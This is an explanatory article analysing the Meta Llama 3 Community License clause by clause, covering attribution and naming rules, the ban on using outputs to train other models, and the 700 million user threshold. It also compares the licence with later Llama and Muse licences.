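# The Meta Llama 3 Community License of April 2024: attribution, naming and commercial terms

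## What the licence grants and what it changed from Llama 2

Meta released its Llama 3 language models on 18 April 2024 under the Meta Llama 3 Community License. Anyone who accepts the terms may run, change and share the models without paying, for business as well as research. The licence sets conditions on credit, the names of new models and the use of text the models generate, and it has further conditions for very large companies. Some of these conditions were new, while Meta carried others over nearly word for word from its July 2023 licence for Llama 2.

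### The models and why they come with a licence

Llama 3 is a family of large language models, programs that learn from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. According to the model card, the technical summary that accompanies the download, the models take only text as input and generate text and code. The April release had two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta (2024), in a letter to the US Copyright Office, described parameters, also called weights, as the numeric values that determine how a model behaves. Each size came in a base version, which continues whatever text it receives, and an instruction-tuned version for dialogue. Meta trained them on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A much larger model was still in training and came out that July under a revised licence.

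Llama 3 has open weights, meaning other people can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines. The smaller model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which some graphics cards for home computers have. Companies that keep their weights private run the model on their own servers and sell access to it, so they can watch for abuse or cut a customer off. Meta has no such control over a downloaded copy and relies mainly on legal terms. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see what users type into a downloaded copy or what it generates, unless they publish the material or send it to Meta.

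People who download Llama 3 can also change it to make derivative models, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Within a week of the release, by Meta's count, users had downloaded the models over 1.2 million times and shared more than 600 derivatives on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Teams at Yale's School of Medicine and the Swiss university EPFL had a medical version ready within 24 hours.

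All of this involves copying and altering something Meta made, which may require permission under copyright or another intellectual property right. Courts and legislators have not settled how far copyright protects weights, which are numbers produced by an automated training process. The licence leaves the question open by granting permission under whatever "intellectual property or other rights" Meta has in the material, without listing them. But the licence is also a contract, so Meta can also rely on the terms the user agreed to.

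### The grant and the parties

In section 1.a, Meta (2024) grants the user a "non-exclusive, worldwide, non-transferable and royalty-free limited license" to use, reproduce, distribute, copy and modify the Llama Materials and to create derivative works from them. The term "Llama Materials" covers the models, their code and their documentation, or any part of these.

The licence is worldwide. It is also non-exclusive, meaning that Meta can give the same rights to everybody else, and royalty-free, meaning that the user owes no fee however much money they make. "Non-transferable" is the term most likely to mislead, because it restricts the licence and not the files. A company cannot sell or assign its own permission to another company, but it can hand over the weights with a copy of the agreement, and the recipient then becomes a licensee. "Limited" means that the rights are subject to the conditions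 in the rest of the document. The grant omits "perpetual" and "irrevocable", which are common in generous licences. The permission lasts until termination, and Meta may terminate it for breach.

Licensees in the European Economic Area or Switzerland contract with Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, and all others contract with Meta Platforms, Inc. An organisation's location is determined by its principal place of business. California law governs the agreement for both groups, and California's courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes.

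The licensee is the person who accepts, or the employer or other organisation on whose behalf that person has authority to accept. A person accepts by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the Llama Materials, so someone who gets the weights from another user can accept the licence without ever seeing Meta's form. The sentence setting out these two routes is part of the agreement, although it is missing from the copy on the Hugging Face download page. It appears in the full copy that accompanies other Llama 3 files and in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison with the next version. Even in the shorter copy, the term begins on acceptance "or access to the Llama Materials" (section 6).

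Meta's instructions told users who downloaded Llama 3 directly from the company to accept the licence on its website and wait for approval. Meta then emailed them a download link that expired within 24 hours. The European Open Source AI Index, a database that rates how open AI models are, criticises the requirement that users sign the licence even to inspect the model.

### Ownership, liability and lawsuits

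Section 5.b covers ownership of derivative models. Meta retains ownership of the Llama Materials and any derivatives that it makes or commissions. The licensee owns the derivative works and modifications that the licensee makes, "as between you and Meta". That phrase limits the clause to those two parties, so it does not protect the licensee against a third party's claim, such as one from the owner of the fine-tuning data.

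Owning modifications to Llama 3 does not free the new model from the licence. If a hospital fine-tunes Llama 3 on its own notes, it owns its modifications, but the resulting file is still largely Meta's work in altered form, and the hospital needs Meta's permission to keep running it. Section 5.b does not mention outputs, the text or code that the model generates. No other clause assigns them to either side, although section 1.b.v restricts one use of them.

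The remaining general terms put nearly all the legal risk on the licensee. Meta supplies the models "as is" and disclaims every warranty the law lets it disclaim, including any promise that the models and their outputs do not infringe other people's rights. It also excludes liability for lost profits and for indirect or punitive damages. The licensee must indemnify Meta against any third party's claim that arises from or relates to the licensee's use or distribution of the models. If a publisher sued Meta because somebody's Llama-based app had reproduced its articles, the app's maker would, on the face of the clause, bear the cost. The clause sets no cap on that cost and makes no exception for Meta's own mistakes. Oddly, and to the licensee's advantage, section 6 does not include section 5, which contains the indemnity, in its list of sections that survive the end of the agreement.

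Section 5.c also ends all of a licensee's rights under the agreement if the licensee files a lawsuit or counterclaim alleging that the Llama Materials or Llama 3's outputs infringe rights it owns or can license. The rights end on the day of filing, whether or not the claim later succeeds. Similar clauses are familiar from software licences, where they discourage patent suits, but Meta's is broader. It covers intellectual property "or other rights" of every kind, so a copyright suit counts. It also applies to suits against "Meta or any entity", so a newspaper that uses Llama 3 in its own office would lose the licence if it sued a different company over that company's Llama outputs. The clause is less clear about a claimant who complains only that Meta copied books or articles during training, since that is not quite an allegation that the finished model infringes.

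### The two licences compared

Llama 2 had been downloaded 170 million times by the time Meta replaced its terms, according to the Meta executive Chris Cox in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts Llama 3, Latest AI Model to Power Chatbots (Correct)* (2024). Developers moving to Llama 3 would have recognised most of the new agreement. The table compares it clause by clause with Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023).

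| Clause | Llama 2 (18 July 2023) | Llama 3 (18 April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.a Grant | Free use, copying, modification and distribution | Same wording |
| 1.b.i What triggers the duties | Making the Llama Materials or a derivative work available to a third party | Distributing or making available the Llama Materials, a derivative work, or a product or service that uses any of them, including another AI model |
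| 1.b.i Copy of the agreement | Goes to the third party | Goes with any Llama Materials provided |
| 1.b.i Badge | None | Prominent display of "Built with Meta Llama 3" |
| 1.b.i Naming rule | None | "Llama 3" at the start of the name of a distributed model made with the Llama Materials |
| 1.b.ii Integrated products | User threshold does not apply to those who receive Llama inside a finished product | Same wording |
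| 1.b.iii "Notice" file | Copyright notice in every distributed copy | Same duty, new model name |
| 1.b.iv Law and Acceptable Use Policy | Licensee must comply with both | Same duty, with the Llama 3 policy |
| 1.b.v Output restriction | No use of the model or its outputs to improve other large language models, except Llama 2 and its derivatives | Same ban; the exception now names Llama 3 |
| 2 User threshold | Separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly active users at Llama 2's release | Same figure, at Llama 3's release |
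| 3 and 4 Warranty and liability | No warranty; liability excluded | Same in substance; slightly longer disclaimer of warranties |
| 5.a Trademarks | Only customary use in describing and redistributing the materials | Same, plus permission to use "Llama 3" for the naming rule |
| 5.b Ownership | Licensee owns its own derivatives | Same wording |
| 5.c Lawsuits and indemnity | Infringement suit ends the licence; licensee indemnifies Meta | Same terms |
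| 6 Term | Until termination | Same wording |
| 7 Governing law | California law and courts | Same wording |

Nearly all the new terms are in section 1.b.i, with a supporting change to the trademark clause. In the Llama 2 licence, that section was a single sentence requiring anyone who gave the model or a derivative to a third party to include a copy of the agreement. The only other credit required was a line of copyright text in a "Notice" file, which is distributed with the weights and which an ordinary user of an app would never see. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* describes explicit attribution as new in Llama 3. That is right about publicly displayed credit, but the Llama 2 licence calls the line in the "Notice" file an "attribution notice".

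The longer list of triggers matters as much as the badge. A shop might run the model on its own servers behind a customer-service chat window, so that customers receive answers but never the weights. Under the Llama 2 wording, the shop most likely made no Llama Materials available and so owed no notice, though a lawyer could dispute the meaning of "make available". Under the Llama 3 wording, the shop plainly offers a service that uses the model, so it must show the badge. It probably does not have to give customers the agreement as well, because that duty still applies to the Llama Materials themselves.

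The naming rule made the trademark change necessary. Section 5.a of the Llama 2 licence barred each side from using the other's names and marks, except as customary in describing and redistributing the materials. Keeping that wording would arguably have forbidden developers from using the name that the new rule required on their models. Meta therefore added a licence to use "Llama 3", solely to comply with the naming rule and subject to its brand guidelines. Any goodwill from that use, meaning the commercial value of the name's reputation, belongs to Meta. The Llama 3.1 licence of July 2024 shortened the required prefix to "Llama", a change marked in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*.

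Of the provisions Meta kept from the Llama 2 licence, the user threshold and the output restriction limit licensees most, and Meta changed little in them beyond the model's name and the release date. The Acceptable Use Policy also remains a binding part of the contract. For Llama 3, it forbids illegal activity, military uses, the operation of critical infrastructure and deception, among other things.

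### Meta's reasons for the new terms

Meta appears to have given no public reason in April 2024 for the badge, the naming rule or the wider reach of section 1.b.i. In its launch announcement, Meta (2024) wrote about matching the best proprietary models and putting Llama 3 "in the hands of the community" but did not discuss the licence terms.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed the licence in a podcast interview with Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*, published the same day. When Patel asked whether Meta expected significant revenue from cloud providers, Zuckerberg explained that the licence limits the largest companies because Meta wanted a share of the income if they resold the model. But that limit dates from Llama 2. In a letter to the Copyright Office a month later, Meta described the Llama 3 release as "consistent with Llama 2" and the licence as "bespoke open-source style", without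 mentioning that the terms had changed.

Meta's current FAQ for all its Llama models gives a more general explanation, presenting the licences as a balance between open access and protection against misuse. That explains the Acceptable Use Policy, but it does not obviously explain the badge or the name prefix, which do little to prevent misuse. Brand recognition is a more likely motive, since section 5.a reserves the goodwill in the name to Meta, but this is an inference from the licence text, and Meta did not say so at the time.

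## Attribution, model names and the use of outputs

Meta's new credit terms are in two sentences of section 1.b.i. The first covers the copy of the agreement and the badge, and applies to anyone who distributes Llama 3 or a derivative model, or offers a product or service that uses one. The second contains the naming rule, and applies to anyone who uses Llama 3 to make or improve an AI model and then releases that model. Neither sentence exempts small or free projects.

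A separate clause, section 1.b.v, restricts how people may use text that Llama 3 generates. Meta dropped that clause and rewrote the credit terms in July 2024.

### The agreement, the badge and the name

Distributors must provide a copy of the agreement "with any such Llama Materials", so someone who posts the weights online can comply by posting the licence next to them. In *Add LLAMA3 Terms*, Hugging Face user michaelfeil submitted the whole agreement as a 117-line file for a fine-tune already on the site.

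Section 1.b.iii requires only a line of copyright text in the "Notice" file that accompanies the weights. Imbue, an AI company, published a model whose Notice file has that line at the top and the full agreement below, so the file also meets the separate requirement to include a copy of the agreement.

A company can display the phrase "Built with Meta Llama 3" on a related website, in the user interface, in a blog post, on an about page or in the product documentation. The licence joins these options with "or", so a company can put the phrase in the manual and leave it off its app's screen. The licence requires the display to be prominent but does not define the term.

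Meta's FAQ gives examples of what counts as prominent display, although Meta wrote them for Llama 3.1 and later, when the phrase was "Built with Llama". Meta accepts the phrase in the first few sentences about a new AI tool on a developer's about page, or in the title, subtitle or opening sentences of a blog post. It does not accept a four-page article that has the phrase only on the last page or in a footnote. The FAQ is not part of the contract, but the April licence also has the words "prominently display", so the examples are a fair guide to what Meta would accept for Llama 3.

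The naming rule is more exact about position, requiring "Llama 3" at the beginning of a model's name. In *please add LLama3 prefix to the model name*, the Hugging Face user vasilee cited the licence and asked Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for developers, to rename its FireFunction v2 model. Fireworks first added the words at the end of the name, then moved them to the beginning after the user pointed out the mistake.

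Even that request spelled the prefix "LLama3", and the licence does not address such variants. Developers often can't keep the space in "Llama 3", because Hugging Face does not allow spaces in the names of model pages. The fine-tune for which michaelfeil submitted the licence has "Llama-3" in its name, and Imbue wrote "llama3". Meta used a hyphen in "Meta-Llama-3-8B", so it would have little basis for objecting to one. "llama3" is further from the licence's wording, but people would still recognise the brand, which seems to be the point of the rule. An abbreviation such as "L3" would be much riskier.

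The rule can also produce clumsy names. Interconnects' *Llama 3* (2024), a newsletter article published on release day, gave the example "Llama-3-tulu-3-70B" for a model in the existing Tulu series. The article compared the licence to an attempted takeover of the ecosystem, arguing that it hardly matters which website hosts the models if they all carry Meta's brand.

Section 5.a permits use of the "Llama 3" trademark only as far as the naming rule requires, and that rule covers AI models, not the apps built on them. A law firm might therefore have to call its published model "Llama 3 Legal" but have no permission to give its app the same name, although it could still use an ordinary description such as "runs on Llama 3". The permission also does not mention the badge, which contains both "Meta" and "Llama 3". Presumably the badge counts as customary use in describing the materials, which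 section 5.a allows separately.

### The ban on improving other language models

Developers often train a model on text generated by another model. This synthetic data is usually much cheaper than paying people to write examples, and developers can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Section 1.b.v rules out much of this by forbidding licensees to use the Llama Materials, or any output or results from them, to "improve any other large language model", except Llama 3 and its derivatives.

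A developer may use the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to write training exercises for the 8-billion one, but may not use the same exercises to train a model from Mistral, a French competitor. Read strictly, the exception for Llama 3 does not seem to cover even Llama 2. The ban on training other models sets no minimum amount of text and, unlike the attribution terms, does not depend on distribution, so it applies even to a model that never leaves a company's own machines.

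"Improve" is a broad term. In section 1.b.i, Meta wrote "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve", so creation and training count there as kinds of improvement. A developer could hardly argue that training a new model from scratch falls outside the ban. The ban might even apply to someone who only uses Llama 3 to grade another model's answers and then trains that model on the good ones.

It is less clear which models the ban stops licensees from improving. The licence does not define "large language model", but most people would not apply the phrase to a system that recognises faces or sorts email. In its FAQ, Meta reads the ban more broadly, as a restriction on training any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise". *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (2024), a survey of synthetic data for models that write code, repeats this broader reading and cites the FAQ.

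The contract does not support that reading well. Meta wrote "AI model" in section 1.b.i, so it could have used that wider term in section 1.b.v, but it wrote "large language model" instead. The agreement incorporates the Acceptable Use Policy but not the FAQ, and the current version of the FAQ is later than the licence. California courts also tend to resolve genuine ambiguity in a standard contract against the party that drafted it. A cautious developer might still follow the FAQ, because it is the best evidence of what Meta would complain about.

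The naming rule is worded to cover every released AI model made with Llama 3. Because developers may not use Llama 3 to make other large language models, the rule applies in practice only to Llama 3's own derivatives and to AI models that are not large language models.

The April text leaves unclear whether the naming rule covers models of other kinds trained on Llama 3's outputs. The ban mentions both the Llama Materials and their outputs, while the naming rule mentions only the Llama Materials. If a developer trains an image classifier on labels that Llama 3 wrote, the developer could argue that the naming rule doesn't apply because only outputs went into the classifier. Meta could answer that the developer had to run Llama 3 to get the labels and so used the Llama Materials to train the classifier. The difference in wording favours the developer, but a court could rule for either side.

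### Four common cases

The table applies the April terms to four situations that developers often meet.

| Situation | Copy of the agreement | Badge | "Llama 3" at start of model name | "Notice" file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune kept in-house | No | No | No | No |
| Published fine-tune | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Hosted chatbot, no weights released | Probably not | Yes | No if the model is unchanged; probably if fine-tuned | No |
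| Released model of another kind, trained on Llama 3 outputs | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | No |

These duties do not apply to an in-house fine-tune because the company does not distribute it or make it available. The licensee is the company itself, so there is only a weak argument that giving its own staff access makes the model available. That argument relies on a very literal reading of the Llama 3 licence, which omits the Llama 2 licence's mention of third parties here. Section 1.b.i does not address the harder case of a sister company or an outside contractor. The output restriction and the Acceptable Use Policy still apply to in-house use.

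For a published fine-tune, the only requirement that is really unclear is the "Notice" file. Section 1.b.iii covers copies of the Llama Materials and, unlike section 1.b.i, does not mention derivative works. But a fine-tune is largely Meta's work, so it probably counts as a copy of part of the materials, and adding the file takes almost no effort.

A hosted chatbot must display the badge, but under the April wording its developer probably doesn't have to supply a copy of the agreement, since users receive no Llama Materials. In its FAQ on the later licences, however, Meta treats a tool or feature built with Llama as a derivative work and expects the developer to supply the agreement or a link to it. A link on the chatbot's website would be an easy precaution.

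Whether the naming rule applies to the chatbot depends on whether the company modified the model. If it runs Llama 3 unchanged, it has no new model to name. If it fine-tuned Llama 3 first, the rule applies if letting people chat with a model counts as making that model available. The phrase "distributed or made available" suggests that availability covers more than handing over files, so it is safer for the company to use the prefix wherever it names the model. The chatbot itself can have any name. The licence has no provision for a company that never gives the underlying model a public name.

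The table does not include new large language models trained on Llama 3's outputs, because section 1.b.v forbids making them. If a developer instead trains Llama 3 itself on those outputs, the result is an ordinary fine-tune.

Hugging Face's filtering of FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection of web text, is a real example of the unclear fourth case. According to The Decoder's *Research shows that high quality education data is key to AI performance*, Hugging Face researchers looked for educational pages by having the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 evaluate FineWeb pages and training a classifier on the results. They kept only text that scored at least 3 out of 5, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

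The classifier's page, updated in *add dataset metadata* (davanstrien, 2024), lists it as a BERT model. BERT is an older and much smaller type of language model, and this one only sorts text. It is named "fineweb-edu-classifier", without "Llama 3", and has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Section 1.b.v probably allows the classifier, since few people would call it a large language model, although Meta's reading in the FAQ would rule it out. Whether its name should have begun with "Llama 3" depends on how one resolves the gap in the naming rule.

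The researchers then trained language models with 1.82 billion parameters on text from the filtered collection, which is harder to classify. Llama 3's scores helped determine which pages stayed in the collection, though it did not write the text. Section 1.b.v forbids using "any output or results" to improve another large language model, but does not specify how indirect a use the ban covers. Meta may also have agreed to the project privately; its FAQ invites people to ask about prohibited or doubtful uses.

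### The July 2024 rewrite for Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1, including a model with 405 billion parameters, on 23 July 2024. Kyle Mitchell's marked-up comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, shows that Meta deleted section 1.b.v, added outputs to the naming rule and shortened the prefix from "Llama 3" to "Llama". Meta also changed the badge requirement to cover a product or service that "contains" the Llama Materials, rather than one that "uses" them. It removed its own name from the badge, and Mitchell suggested that the company wanted Llama to look more like a community project.

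The deletion helped developers most, because they could now use Llama 3.1 to write training data for any model, including a competitor of Llama. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) presented the change as part of the launch and listed synthetic data and distillation as uses for the largest model. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in his own *Introducing Llama 3.1*, welcomed the change as significant and quoted Meta's statement that it was allowing this "for the first time".

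Joe Spisak, who led product work on Llama, explained the decision two days after the release in Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*. Spisak said that it took many meetings with Zuckerberg and that Meta wanted "maximal adoption". Researchers had been asking to use the outputs, and similar limits on closed models had long been a "pain point". Spisak also called the 405-billion-parameter model a "massive teacher for other models", and Meta had already used it to improve its own smaller ones. Few outside developers could afford to run the model every day, so keeping the ban would have removed one of their main reasons to want it.

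Public complaints may have helped too. A Hugging Face user, mrfakename, had asked Meta to relax the Llama 3 terms, listing the output restriction, the attribution requirement and the naming rule among the obstacles. The user argued that a more permissive licence had led to many fine-tunes of another model, Phi 2. Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy* also said community pressure was the likely cause. It added that the April terms had worked against each other, because Meta wanted to spread the Llama name but had blocked synthetic data, one of the main ways to spread it.

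The new naming rule removed that conflict but placed a burden on developers. Anyone who trains a model on Llama 3.1's outputs and releases it must put "Llama" at the start of its name, even if the model has no other connection with Meta. In Meta's example, a developer who uses the largest Llama 3.1 model to generate extra training data for their own model must name the finished model this way. The rule also closed the gap in the April text, since it now mentions outputs and applies to AI models of every kind.

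The licence for Qwen, a rival model family, is less demanding than Meta's. It also requires credit when developers train on Qwen's outputs, according to *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs*, but a line such as "Improved using Qwen" in the product documentation is enough, so the new model can keep its own name.

The change from "uses" to "contains" made clear that a model trained only on Llama's outputs does not need the "Built with Llama" badge, because it contains none of Llama's weights. Meta confirms this in the FAQ. The effect on apps is less certain. An app that sends its questions to another company's Llama server arguably uses Llama without containing it, but Meta says in the FAQ that it still expects the badge on any product "built on" Llama, so the new wording may not exempt such apps.

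The shorter prefix is a smaller convenience, since developers no longer have to put a version number at the front of the name and can keep the same prefix across Llama versions. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same rule.

Some developers disliked the new terms as well. In *llama3.1 license restrictions*, Araki described a developer who fine-tunes Llama 3.1 to correct grammar and runs a dataset through it. Araki argued that any model trained on the corrected data would then need the Llama name, even though people wrote nearly all of the text. That reading is plausible, because the rule sets no minimum amount of Llama output and no limit on the number of steps between Llama and the final model. Araki also feared that a video would need the badge if Llama had written its description, but admitted that this might be wrong. This second reading is almost certainly wrong, because the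 naming rule covers only AI models and a paragraph of text does not contain the Llama Materials.

None of this changed the terms for the April models. Meta's announcement referred loosely to outputs from "Llama models", but the new licence covers Llama 3.1, and Meta's FAQ still lists Llama 2 and Llama 3 as restricted. A developer with a dataset generated with Llama 3 in May 2024 therefore cannot use it to train a different language model, even if that model has "Llama" in its name. The safe course is to regenerate the data with Llama 3.1 or a later version.

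## The 700 million user threshold

Section 2, which Meta carried over from Llama 2, excludes the largest technology companies from the free licence. A company needs a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly active users when Llama 3 came out. Later growth or decline in users does not change this requirement, but the common summary, "free unless you have 700 million users", omits the date of the count.

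### How the test works

Meta tied the test to the release date, 18 April 2024, and to the number of users "in the preceding calendar month", which was March 2024. A company that first downloads Llama 3 in 2026 must still use its March 2024 figure.

The count covers all products and services "made available by or for Licensee, or Licensee's affiliates", whether or not they use Llama. A company with 800 million people on its messaging app therefore could not put Llama 3 into a photo editor with few users. The words "by or for" also cover services that a contractor runs for the company. The licence does not define "affiliate", but in commercial contracts the word normally means companies under common control, such as a parent and its subsidiaries.

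A company above the threshold must request a licence, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". Until Meta "expressly" grants it, the company has no rights under the agreement, so it may not run the model even for internal research. Section 2 sets no price, criteria or deadline for Meta's decision. An engineer at such a company could still accept the licence personally for a project at home, because the engineer, not the employer, would be the licensee.

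### Growth after the release date

A company that grows past 700 million users after March 2024 keeps its Llama 3 licence. Section 2 tests user numbers only once, and Meta may terminate the agreement only for breach, which does not include growth. A company founded after April 2024 had no users in March 2024, so the threshold never applies to it unless it belongs to a group that exceeded 700 million users that month.

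Press coverage helps explain the common misreading. *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023), a Fortune article on the Llama 2 licence, first described the clause as covering companies with 700 million users or more, and gave the month of the count only further down.

The fixed date also works against companies that shrink. A company with 720 million users in March 2024 and 500 million a year later still has no rights under the Llama 3 licence.

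However, each new version of Llama came with a new test. Meta kept the clause and the 700 million figure through Llama 4 but changed the version name, and with it the test date. The table shows an imaginary firm that grows from 650 million users in March 2024 to 900 million a year later.

| Licence | Release date | Month counted | Firm's users that month | Covered by the free licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
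| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | March 2024 | 650 million | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | June 2024 | 690 million | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | August 2024 | 740 million | No |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 December 2024 | November 2024 | 800 million | No |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | March 2025 | 900 million | No |

The firm can keep using Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and build new products on them, as long as it follows the other terms. It needs Meta's permission to use Llama 3.2 and all later versions. Since newer models soon outperform older ones, its lasting right to Llama 3 and 3.1 loses value each year.

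### When a giant buys a small licensee

It is unclear whether the licence's user threshold applies to a start-up that uses Llama 3 after a company above the threshold buys it. Suppose the start-up had 2 million users in March 2024 and the buyer had a billion. The start-up was below the threshold on the release date, when the buyer was not yet its affiliate. Meta could argue that the buyer is an affiliate now and that its products had a billion users in March 2024. Exempting the start-up fits the grammar better, because the clause describes the position "on the Meta Llama 3 version release date", but Meta did not specify when a company must have been an affiliate.

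The form of the purchase also matters, because the grant in section 1.a is non-transferable. If the buyer takes over the start-up's assets, or absorbs the start-up so that it no longer exists, the buyer needs its own licence and fails the test. If the buyer purchases the shares and runs the start-up as a subsidiary, the licensee is still the same company, so its permission probably continues.

In California, a merger may transfer a software licence even if the licensee survives as a subsidiary. A federal court there held in *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991) that such a merger had transferred a licence without the licensor's consent. A Delaware court declined to follow that decision in 2013. A cautious buyer would ask Meta before the deal closes.

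Even if the start-up keeps its own licence, that licence does not extend to the parent. If the parent put Llama 3 into its main app, it would be using the model itself and would need Meta's permission.

### Llama inside a finished product

Under section 1.b.ii, section 2 does not apply to anyone who receives the Llama Materials, or a derivative model, from a licensee "as part of an integrated end user product". A company above the 700 million user threshold can therefore use Llama in such a product without asking Meta. For example, a social network with a billion users could buy a help-desk program containing a fine-tuned Llama 3 from a small software firm and install it on its own servers. Without the exception, the software firm would have to turn away its largest customers or send them to Meta first. The exception removes only section 2, so the customer still has to follow the Acceptable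 Use Policy and the output restriction.

The licence exempts those who receive Llama 3 as part of an integrated end-user product from section 2, but does not define such a product. A help-desk program clearly counts and bare weights clearly do not, so a company above the user threshold cannot avoid section 2 by having a small contractor download the files and pass them on.

The exception is harder to apply when programmers at a company above the threshold build a toolkit containing Llama 3 into the company's own app. The programmers are arguably the toolkit's end users, but its whole purpose is to become part of another product, so Meta would have a good argument that the exception does not cover it.

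A company above the threshold might also send its users' questions to a Llama model on another company's servers. It then receives no Llama Materials, so the exception does not apply. It may not need the exception, because the host copies and runs the model. The licence does not address this arrangement directly, so a careful company would want its contract with the host to cover it.

### Who counts as an active user

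Section 2 does not define "monthly active users". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes them as users who access or use the products and services of the licensee and its affiliates. Its examples include people who use an online service and the monthly "users/customers" of the licensee's software applications or hardware devices. A phone maker would count people who use its phones, even if they never open an account with the company.

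This definition is broad and leaves open how to count people who use more than one product. A group with two apps, each with 400 million users, exceeds the threshold if it adds the figures, but may be well under it if most people use both and each is counted once. "Users" most naturally means people, which favours counting each person once. However, companies often cannot match accounts across their apps, so they may not know the true number.

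It is less clear who counts as a user for component makers such as Qualcomm, which Meta announced as a partner for Llama 2 and which makes chips for other companies' phones. Someone who owns such a phone is clearly a user of the phone maker's product, but might or might not count as a user of Qualcomm's. A court would not have to follow the FAQ on any of this.

### Companies over the line

In the Fortune article on Llama 2, Robison reported that Snapchat had reached 750 million monthly users earlier in 2023, that the research firm Insider Intelligence expected TikTok to have 834.3 million that year, and that WeChat had passed 700 million in 2016. Snapchat would have had to lose at least 50 million users in about a year to qualify for Llama 3, which is unlikely.

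Other figures are closer to the test month. Tencent reported about 1.36 billion monthly users for WeChat and its Chinese version, Weixin, at the end of March 2024. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said the same month that the app had 900 million users. In February 2024, Apple reported more than 2.2 billion active devices. Many people own several, but Apple probably still had more than 700 million users. Google and Microsoft were surely above the threshold too, since each has an operating system that runs on more than a billion devices.

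OpenAI was probably below the 700 million user threshold. Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at Hugging Face, told Fortune in July 2023 that ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million monthly users. It would have needed to grow sevenfold in about eight months to exceed the threshold. OpenAI could therefore probably use Llama 3 for free despite being a prominent rival to Meta in AI, although not to improve its own language models.

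Analysts who spoke to Fortune saw the clause as a move against competitors. Rajesh Kandaswamy of the research firm Gartner said it seemed meant to stop large technology rivals from benefiting from Meta's work. Andrew Cornwall of Forrester, another research firm, thought it would encourage cooperation from partners that are "too big to sue or buy". Meta declined to comment at the time. Zuckerberg later explained the clause to Patel as a way to share in resale income. That explanation fits cloud providers better than consumer apps such as Snapchat and Telegram.

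### Deals with cloud hosts

Companies above the threshold can still offer Llama if they reach an agreement with Meta. In the same interview with Patel, Zuckerberg said Meta had deals for Llama 2 with basically all the major cloud companies, which offered it as a hosted service. In its FAQ, Meta lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud among the partners that host and distribute Llama models. Meta also warns users that hosts may add their own terms, so customers who get Llama through a cloud service may need to read a second contract.

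In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit that authors brought over the training of Llama, the plaintiffs' lawyers stated in a filing that Meta receives a percentage of the revenue that companies hosting Llama earn from its users. A less redacted version of the filing became public in March 2025. It did not identify the hosts that pay, so it does not show that any particular payment came from a section 2 licence. A host below the 700 million user threshold might have agreed to share revenue for other reasons, such as early access to new models or technical help.

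### How much the threshold matters

Section 2 can be criticised because a company cannot always tell whether it is over the threshold and, if it is, can use the model only if Meta chooses to allow it. The licence does not define "active user" or "affiliate" and provides no way to settle a disagreement about the count except in court. Meta can also refuse a request for permission without giving a reason.

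The usual reply, that nearly all developers have far fewer than 700 million users, is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness. A firm with 5 million users does not need to know whether to count the same person twice, and the few companies near the threshold can afford lawyers or ask Meta.

The 700 million user threshold is a weaker answer to the complaint about Meta's discretion, because it can affect small firms through the companies they deal with. A start-up that sells fine-tuned models as files cannot count on selling to the largest customers, since they would need Meta's consent to run them. A company above the threshold that was thinking of buying the start-up would also have to consider whether it could use the technology in its own products. Neither problem is likely to ruin a business, but a developer who hopes to sell to a very large company has a reason to think about section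 2 early.

### From a user count to a revenue limit

Meta did not use the Llama terms for the open-weight models it released in 2026. Hugging Face (2026) announced the first of them, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. Meta distilled the 30-billion-parameter model from Muse Spark, a larger model then available only through Meta's own services. Muse Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with no user threshold, badge or naming rule, so Apple or Tencent could use the model without asking Meta. People who redistribute it mainly have to include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed.

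Meta returned to its own licence for Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model released on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the Muse Model License's "limited commercial terms" as letting many developers use the model for free, but gives no figures. Two published accounts of the licence agree that the limit involves $20 million in revenue but differ on almost all the other details.

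*Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that a company needs a separate agreement only if it charges customers for access to a copy it hosts and its gross revenue over 12 months exceeds $20 million. Developers who adapt the model or ship it inside their own software pay nothing. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) puts the limit at more than $20 million a month across the deploying company's entire business.

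The two versions differ by a factor of twelve and cover different companies. A hosting firm with revenue of $5 million a month would need an agreement on Riley's account but not on Lambert's. A retailer that earns $100 million a month and uses the model in its own shopping assistant would need one only on Lambert's. Until Meta or a court clarifies the point, a company in either situation should rely on the licence's wording, not a summary.

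Neither account mentions a count of users. A revenue limit on hosting would fit Zuckerberg's stated reason for the Llama threshold much better than the threshold did. Section 2 applied to Snapchat whether or not it resold Llama, while a cloud company with few users could earn a lot from hosting the model and owe Meta nothing under that section. Lambert noted that other developers of open-weight models also use revenue limits, to set up revenue sharing with companies that resell access.

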